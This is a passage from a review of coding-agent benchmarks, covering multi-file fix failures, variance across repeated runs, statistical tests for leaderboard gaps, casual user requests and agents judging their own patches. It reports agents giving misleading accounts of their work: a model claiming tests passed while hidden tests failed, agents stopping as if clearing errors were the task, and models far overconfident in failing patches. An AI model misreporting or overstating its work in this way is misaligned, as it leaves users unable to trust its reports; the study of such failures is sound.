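The patches work with Django's default database settings but fail for projects that use this PostgreSQL feature. Jiang and colleagues recommend that agents search the whole repository for related code, in this case every class that inherits from `BaseConstraint`.

They attributed only 17 of the 243 failures they studied to localization, but a short search rarely causes failure on Verified. *RepoMirage* (2026) reports that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the Verified tasks it solved, and at most three in 88.0%.

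Newer models still make this mistake. In *WideSWE* (2026), agents must change two repositories that depend on each other. One task involved the programming language Rust and its package manager, Cargo. A Claude Opus model edited both repositories but left out a script called `bootstrap.py`, which it treated as separate. Its patch passed Cargo's tests but failed Rust's. A GPT model included the script and passed both sets of tests.

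**A keyword leads to the wrong file.** The issue for pylint-6386 reports a fault in the short form of the `verbose` option. According to Liu and colleagues, the agent searched for "verbose" several times and found matches in documentation, settings and code. It then edited `options.py`, which describes the options, but the fault was in three other files that process command-line arguments. The agent had relied on a keyword from the user's description of the symptom and never traced how the program handles an option.

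**Two halves of a feature no longer match.** Claude 4.5 Sonnet's patch for astropy-14182 changed how tables are written but not how they are read. It failed because the reading code starts reading data at a fixed line, but each extra header row moves the data down. The gold patch calculates the starting line from the number of header rows.

Both halves of this fix are in the same file, so the difficulty comes from the number of places in the code that must be consistent with each other. The number of files is only a rough measure of that difficulty.

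*WideSWE* describes a similar failure across two repositories, one that produces data and one that reads it. A DeepSeek model edited both and reported that each repository's own tests passed. But its new code dropped an empty field, and both repositories failed the hidden tests. A Claude Opus model passed the output of the first program to the second and checked the result, and its patch succeeded. The same kind of check, writing a table and reading it back, would have exposed the error in astropy.

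Agents may also find it harder to write a test that would show that part of a fix is missing. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) asked agents to write tests that reproduce known bugs. In most programming languages, they succeeded less often when the developers' fix had changed several files.

### Losing track of earlier edits

An agent can find every place that needs a change and still fail to account for its own earlier edits. Liu and colleagues saw agents search for original text that they had already replaced.

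Gautam, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *RefactorBench*, using 100 handwritten tasks in nine Python projects. Each task requires the agent to reorganise code across at least two files. The reference solutions change 4.3 files on average and 31 at most.

| Who attempted the tasks | Instructions | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with GPT-4 | Vague | 12% |
| SWE-agent with GPT-4 | Short but complete | 22% (18% in one passage) |
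| SWE-agent with GPT-4 | Detailed, naming every file to edit | 27% |
| SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Detailed, naming every file to edit | 35% |
| One developer, five minutes per task | Short but complete | 87% |

The developer used a full code editor, which can rename a function in every file at once. Better tools may therefore explain part of the human advantage.

No agent solved a task that required changes in more than six files. Even with the detailed instructions, agents did not edit the target file in about 44% of the tests that checked for a change. Poor search cannot explain these omissions, because the instructions named the files.

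SWE-agent's design probably contributed. It shows the model only the last five outputs in full, and GPT-4's runs averaged 58.5 actions, so the model could no longer see the results of most of its earlier edits. Gautam and colleagues therefore changed the scaffold to keep a summary of all edits so far and show it to the model before each new command. This raised the share of tasks solved by a relative 43.9%, averaged over the three kinds of instructions. A gain of that size would raise a baseline of 22% to about 32%.

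The model in this experiment is given as GPT-4o in the text but as GPT-4 in a chart caption, so a newer model could explain some of the gain. That effect is probably small, because GPT-4o in a later version of SWE-agent, without the summary, solved only 21% of the tasks with the short instructions.

Reorganising code often means breaking it temporarily, and SWE-agent's syntax check, which had helped with bug fixes, rejected such edits. In one project, each rejection added an average of about 1,466 tokens of code and error messages to the record. Some agents worked through a series of these errors and then stopped, as if clearing them had been the task.

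### The odds of getting every edit right

Suppose that a fix needs four edits, and that an agent finds and makes each one correctly 95% of the time. If the edits succeed or fail independently, the chance that all four are right is:

`0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81`

An agent that is wrong on one edit in twenty therefore fails almost one task in five. The effect grows with the number of edits:

| Success rate per edit | 1 edit | 2 edits | 4 edits | 10 edits |
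|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 66% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 81% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% | 90% |

This also helps explain why the gap can shrink quickly as models improve. Raising the success rate per edit from 95% to 99% increases the chance of a correct fix by 4 points if the fix needs one edit, but by about 30 points if it needs ten.

Edits in the same patch are not independent, because they all depend on one reading of the issue. If each of four edits is right 95% of the time, the agent will succeed between 80% and 95% of the time, depending on how the errors are distributed across runs. The rate is 95% if misreading the issue is the only cause of error, because the agent then gets all four edits right or all four wrong. It falls to 80% if no run contains more than one wrong edit, because the four 5% error rates then add up.

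That rate may also fall during a run. A wrong first edit can lead the agent to get the next one wrong, and the agent more easily overlooks earlier edits when the record of the run is long.

The rate also varies greatly from task to task. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) analysed repeated runs by one model in OpenHands on 45,769 tasks. The agent solved 49.8% of the tasks in every run, solved 32.5% in none, and had mixed results on the other 17.7%. If most failures were random slips, many more tasks would have mixed results.

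### Number of files or difficulty?

Tasks that require changes to more files are usually harder in other ways too. They tend to need longer patches, and on SWE-bench Verified, tasks with longer gold patches also have higher time estimates.

Liu and colleagues reported results by time and by number of files separately, so their figures cannot show how much each matters. An extreme case shows how large the overlap could be. Verified has 45 tasks estimated at an hour or more, of which each scaffold solved 13% to 20%. Suppose that all 45 were multi-file tasks and that the other 26 multi-file tasks took 15 minutes to an hour, a group in which OpenHands solved 44%. Difficulty alone would then predict:

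`45 × (0.13 to 0.20) + 26 × 0.44 = 17 to 20 successes`

OpenHands had 18. The real overlap is probably smaller, in which case the number of files could explain some of the gap. But the data do not rule out that difficulty explains all of it.

*Kozuchi Agent* (2026) tried to separate the effect of patch size from that of task difficulty on Verified. Its agent solved 81.7% of the tasks for which it wrote a patch of one to four lines, and 41.7% of those for which it wrote more than 100 lines. After a statistical adjustment for how hard other systems found each task, patch size no longer had a significant effect. This adjustment may remove too much, because if large patches are hard for every system, the measure of difficulty already includes the effect of size.

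Al-Haque and Johnson used the gold patch, the repository and the wording of the request to predict fairly well which tasks the agent would solve. Given one solved and one unsolved task, their model should rate the solved one as more likely to be solved about 86% of the time. The most important features were how scattered the edits were and how large the repository was. They dropped the total number of files because it overlapped too much with other features, so their result supports the idea that scattered edits make a task harder, but it doesn't show the separate effect of the number of files.

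Unfair tests also contribute to these failures. Aggarwal and Hu flagged overly strict tests in 58% of the Verified tasks estimated to take over an hour, compared with 13% of those estimated to take under 15 minutes. The table gives average resolve rates for the 30 best submissions.

| Estimated time to fix | Tasks flagged | Resolve rate, flagged | Resolve rate, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 26 of 194 | 41% | 93% |
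| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 65 of 261 | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 26 of 45 | 16% | 68% |

Across all tasks, the resolve rate falls 48 points, from about 86% for the shortest group to 38% for the longest. Among tasks without a flag, it falls only 25 points, so unfair tests could explain about half of the apparent effect of difficulty. Unfair tests may also lower the resolve rate on multi-file tasks, because a longer change contains more names and details that the tests can require.

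The number of files in the gold patch is also a poor measure of how many files an agent must change. Agentless passed 13 tasks whose gold patches changed several files, and it edited a single file in 12 of them. Only 6 of its 497 patches changed more than one file. Deng and colleagues left Agentless out of their main tests on SWE-bench Pro because it had trouble editing several files.

Some of those 12 patches may be neat alternatives to the developers' fix, and others may be incomplete. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) removed each block of code in turn from the developers' patches for Verified and reran the hidden tests. The tests still passed in 33% of cases. When they also checked how the program behaved on other inputs, only 3% of the blocks seemed unnecessary. An agent can therefore omit part of a multi-file fix and still pass.

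### Larger changes on SWE-bench Pro

Deng and colleagues found that success rates on the original SWE-bench Pro fell sharply as fixes spanned more files. The gap between the leading models and smaller ones widened when a fix changed more than three files. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 still solved more than 10% of the tasks that required changes to ten or more files, while models with public weights solved almost none.

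The groups with the largest changes (ten or more files, or over 500 lines) contain only about 20 to 30 tasks each. If a model solved 3 of 25, its true solve rate could be between 4% and 30%.

The limits of $2 and 50 turns per run probably made the decline steeper, because an agent reaches both sooner when it changes ten files than when it changes one. Deng and colleagues did not publish a breakdown of the uncapped results by number of files.

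### Building on one's own code

All these tasks end after one change. In ordinary work, a programmer returns to the same code many times, and an early mistake can make every later change harder.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 problems divided into 196 stages. The agent writes a program from scratch, then extends it at each stage without seeing the earlier conversation or the tests. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that built the first version around Python alone has to rewrite much of it.

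None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best model was GPT-5.5, whose program passed every test of the new features at 28.1% of the stages, but also passed all the tests from earlier stages at only 14.8%. Because earlier tests still count at later stages, one uncorrected mistake can make every later stage fail.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the individual steps but solved only 18.5% of the whole tasks. In the hardest tasks, the agent builds a system and then changes how that system behaves from release to release. No model solved more than 8.8% of these.

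Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code. Their measure of "erosion" shows how much of a program's complexity sits in overgrown functions. It gives each function a weight:

`weight = complexity × √(lines of code)`

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through a function. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20 and four 25-line functions, each with a complexity of 5. The large function weighs 200 and the small ones weigh 25 each, so erosion is 200 ÷ 300, or 67%.

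That is close to the agents' average of 68%. The average for 473 human-written Python projects was 34%, with little difference between hobby projects and famous ones. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240, with nearly identical code for each of seven command-line options.

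Instructions can improve the initial quality of an agent's code. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 which bad habits to avoid, the average erosion in its code fell from 49% to 21%, below the human average. For most models, quality still declined from stage to stage.

With the tidier code, GPT-5.5's test score fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, or from 29 stages to 18. Messy code may still make later changes harder, as it does for human programmers, but this experiment provides no evidence that it caused the agents' failures.

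## How much results vary between runs and with the wording of a request

Most published resolve rates come from one attempt per task. Someone who relies on an agent also needs to know whether it would solve the same task again. Researchers who repeat the attempts report three figures:

- **Average success** is the share of all attempts that succeed, often written pass@1.
- **Success at least once** is the share of tasks that the agent solves in one or more of k attempts, or pass@k.
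- **Success every time** is the share of tasks that it solves in all k attempts, or pass^k.

Two agents with the same average score can differ greatly in how likely they are to solve a task at least once in several attempts, and how likely they are to solve it every time. Suppose agent A has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while agent B always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. In three attempts, A's probability of solving a given task at least once is `1 − 0.2³ = 0.992`, and its probability of solving it every time is `0.8³ = 0.512`.

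| Three attempts per task | Average | At least once | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| Agent B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Both agents score about 80% on a single run, so one resolve rate does not measure how reliable an agent is. Agent A is more useful to someone who can recognise a correct patch among three, while Agent B is better for repeating a kind of job it is known to handle.

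### What repeated runs have found

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest study of repeated runs. It tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings, running each one ten times without changes on all 500 Verified tasks. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points.

To estimate success over k attempts from `m` runs, of which `c` succeeded, they used these formulas and averaged the results over all tasks:

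```
at least once = 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)
every time    = C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)
```

`C(a, b)` is the number of ways to choose `b` items from `a`. If an agent solves a task in 6 of 10 runs, there are 120 ways to choose three of the runs. Four of these contain only failures and 20 contain only successes, so the agent has an estimated 96.7% chance of solving the task at least once in three runs and a 16.7% chance of solving it every time.

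The table also includes a smaller test from *SWE-Doctor* (2026), which presents an agent that diagnoses bugs by running tests. DeepSWE-preview is a coding model unrelated to Datacurve's benchmark.

| Agent | Tasks | Average | At least once in five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | Verified (500) | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | Verified (500) | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
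| SWE-Doctor with GPT-5.4 mini | Pro (50) | 54.0% | 70.0% | not given |

Real agents fall between A and B. If Devstral-2 had the same 63.5% chance on every task, it would solve 99% of tasks in at least one of five attempts and 10% in all five. Instead, it seems to solve many tasks nearly every time, fail many others nearly every time, and get mixed results on about a quarter.

Extra attempts also bring smaller and smaller gains. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on SWE-bench Lite, the second attempt raised the share of tasks solved at least once by 6 percentage points, and the sixth raised it by 1.3.

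Jiang and colleagues, who classified the failures of three newer models, ran each model three times on 100 Verified tasks. The figures below come from their counts of failed runs and mixed results, and are exact for Gemini and accurate to within a few points for the other two models.

| Model | Average | At least once | Every time | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 76.7% | 82–87% | 66–71% | 16 |
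| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.7% | 76% | 69% | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.7% | 75–79% | 61–65% | 14 |

Jiang and colleagues call Gemini the most stable of the three and therefore the most predictable to use. But Claude may have solved as many tasks in every run as Gemini did, plus others in only some runs.

The models differed more in token use and cost than in their scores. In successful runs, GPT-5 processed about 107,000 tokens of input, Gemini 485,000 and Claude 605,000. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, tested two of these models on 50 other Verified tasks and found that a run cost $0.62 with GPT-5 and $3.26 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Three GPT-5 runs therefore cost less than one Claude run. They solved 58% of the tasks at least once, while a single Claude run solved 65%. To benefit from the three runs, a user would have to know which patch was right.

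Agents are less consistent on SWE Atlas. Raghavendra and colleagues found that scores there were two to three times lower when an agent had to succeed in all three attempts than when one success was enough.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model usually picks each token at random, giving likelier tokens a higher chance. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at 0 the model should always pick the likeliest token. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied at temperature 0. Servers process requests in changing groups and on different hardware, which causes tiny rounding differences that can change which token ranks as likeliest. A temperature of 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average in nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%, though it made no clear difference to Devstral-2.

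Once two runs differ by one token, the model works from different text at every later step. In the runs that Bjarnason and colleagues compared, the first difference appeared within the first 1% of the trajectory. In two runs on django-9296, a task about splitting lists into pages, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model searched a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file. In the second, it searched a whole folder, read more of the code and solved the task. A single pair of runs cannot prove that the wording decided the outcome.

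The computing resources available to an agent also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that giving the agent five times as much memory raised its score by 1.54 points on 227 SWE-bench tasks, with ten runs each. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks need more computing power, the difference between strict resource limits and none was 6 points. Some models began one of those tasks by installing a large set of data-analysis libraries, and under the strict limits they ran out of memory before writing any code.

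Time limits can have a similar effect, because a slow reply from the model's server leaves the agent less time to work. Anthropic noticed that scores changed with the time of day but did not measure by how much. The Terminal-Bench team has since adjusted the benchmark's limits on time, processing power and memory, and reports fewer timeouts and less noise in version 4.0.

Finally, a test can give different results for the same patch. Epoch AI leaves out 16 Verified tasks, whose problems it attributes mainly to tests that need a network connection and to incompatible software versions. Inconsistent tests do not explain the variation Jiang and colleagues found, because they graded every patch three times and got the same result each time.

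### Which gaps between scores mean something

Even an agent that never varied would have an uncertain score, because another set of similar tasks might have been easier or harder. For a resolve rate `p` on `n` tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is:

`1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)`

A score of 80% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. For a score of 70% on the 113 tasks of DeepSWE, the margin is about 8.4 points. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's leaderboard averages four runs per agent, which reduces the chance variation between runs but not the error from the choice of tasks.

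The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, which is doubtful because nearly half of Verified comes from Django. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that account for clusters of related tasks, and these usually produce a wider margin of error.

If two agents with scores near 80% attempted separate sets of 500 tasks, only a gap of about 5 points or more would be convincing. Leaderboards give every agent the same tasks, which allows a paired comparison. This leaves out the tasks that both agents solve or both fail, and tests whether the remaining ones favour one agent more than chance would. The same gap of 2 points can then be strong evidence or almost none:

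| Tasks only A solves | Tasks only B solves | Gap on 500 tasks | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 points | 0.2% |
| 40 | 50 | 2 points | 34% |

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) calculates the smallest gap that such a test can confirm. One agent must solve at least six tasks that the other fails, and fail none that the other solves, because six coin tosses all land the same way 3% of the time and five do so 6% of the time. The smallest gap is therefore 1.2 points on Verified, 5.3 points on DeepSWE and 12.5 points on a SWE-bench sample of 48 tasks. Because agents usually solve somewhat different tasks, a real difference on that sample would have to be 20.7 points for the test to detect it four times out of five.

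By this standard, many rankings are not meaningful. Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro differed by three tasks in Vals AI's tests on Verified, too few for any paired test to show a significant difference. In a study of how leaderboard scores converge, Liu and colleagues compared each of the thirty best Verified submissions with the next one down and found no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs. When they compared every submission with the leader, they found three rough groups of 8, 12 and 10 submissions. Chance cannot explain larger gaps, such as the 28 points between GPT-5 and Opus 5 on Verified, or the 16 points between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on DeepSWE when it was released.

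*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that researchers can detect differences several times smaller when they combine pairing with averaging over several runs. With the typical variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, detecting a 2-point improvement on a fixed set of tasks takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36.

None of these methods corrects for unequal conditions. If one company's agent had more memory or time, more runs would only measure that advantage more precisely. Anthropic therefore advises being sceptical of gaps below 3 points unless the agents' set-ups are documented and match.

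### Shorter requests

Issues in SWE-bench also differ from most requests people type to a coding agent. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, compared 718 opening requests from real coding sessions with the task descriptions in Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the user stated only the problem, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that bare. Most real requests were also casual in tone, while 94% of the benchmark descriptions were formal.

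Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests. A language model sorted each issue's sentences by type, such as the problem, the desired behaviour and the steps to reproduce the bug, and rephrased them casually. The researchers kept only the types that real users tend to include. The code and hidden tests stayed the same. Seven models attempted each version three times in mini-SWE-agent.

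| Model | Original description | Realistic request | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | 8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | 5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | 5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | 4.0 |

The average drop was 6.4 points. It was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for new features (3.7 points).

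The order of the models also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth to second. This is weak evidence that realistic requests favour different models, because MiMo leads Qwen3.7 Plus by only half a point in the new order. Kim and colleagues report a significant shift of 3.7 points between these two models, but the scores in the table imply a shift of 1.5 points.

To find out which information mattered, the researchers tested four of the models with one type of information removed at a time. For bug fixes, leaving out the reproduction steps, the details of the user's system and other background lowered the resolve rate by only 1.8 points in total. Leaving out the desired behaviour as well lowered it by another 8.0 points. The casual tone by itself had no consistent effect. For new features, leaving out the user's reason for wanting the feature lowered the resolve rate by 3.4 points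 on average, but the effect was clear for only one model.

A user who writes "Server crashes on empty input, fix it" could therefore help the agent by adding what the server should do instead. Otherwise the agent has to choose between, say, an error message and an empty reply, and the hidden tests may accept only one. Some of the drop probably comes from reasonable choices that fail the tests.

The drop could also be smaller across the full benchmarks. Kim and colleagues used only tasks whose original issue contained every type of information, so these issues had the most information to lose. They did not test any of the leading models, and the agents could not ask the user questions.

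### Whether agents can tell that a patch is wrong

Repeated attempts and vague requests would matter less if agents could detect their own failures. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. After an agent had written a patch, a fresh copy of the same model, which could not run any code, read the task, the patch and the changed code, and estimated the probability that the patch was correct.

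| Model | Average estimate | Patches that passed | Ability to rank patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The last column is the probability that the model gives a passing patch a higher estimate than a failing one; guessing would give 0.5. The models were far too confident and could barely tell passing patches from failing ones. The estimates they made before starting work ranked the tasks slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, though with 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

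Unfair tests in SWE-bench Pro explain part of the overconfidence. Datacurve's error rates imply that the true success rates were, on average, about 15.5 points higher than measured. After that correction, the estimates would still be 18 to 40 points too high. Wrong grades also make the models' ability to rank patches look worse than it is.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs made every model less overconfident across all tasks. It also seemed to help Claude and Gemini separate good patches from bad ones, but GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates for both by the same amount. In one Open Library task, a patch that failed had added a field to the list of data that a search should fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave the field out of the result, and gave it 25%.

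Agreement between runs does not reliably show that a patch is correct. Mehta ran four models five times on each of 50 Verified tasks. On 19 of the tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs and every patch failed. The failed patches for a task often resembled one another, which suggests that the model kept misreading the issue in the same way, although patches for the same bug tend to look alike anyway and some of these tasks may have unfair tests. Eight of the 50 tasks were not solved by any model in any run. Telling GPT-5 to first explain the bug or write a failing test barely changed its resolve rate.

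Mehta also gave the models the original bug reports for ten tasks in which the developers' fix was already in place. The right response was to change nothing, but the models submitted changes in most runs. Each model's rate was between 60% and 90%, and GPT-5 had the lowest, at 60%. The count includes any change, so some of these patches may have been harmless, such as an extra test.
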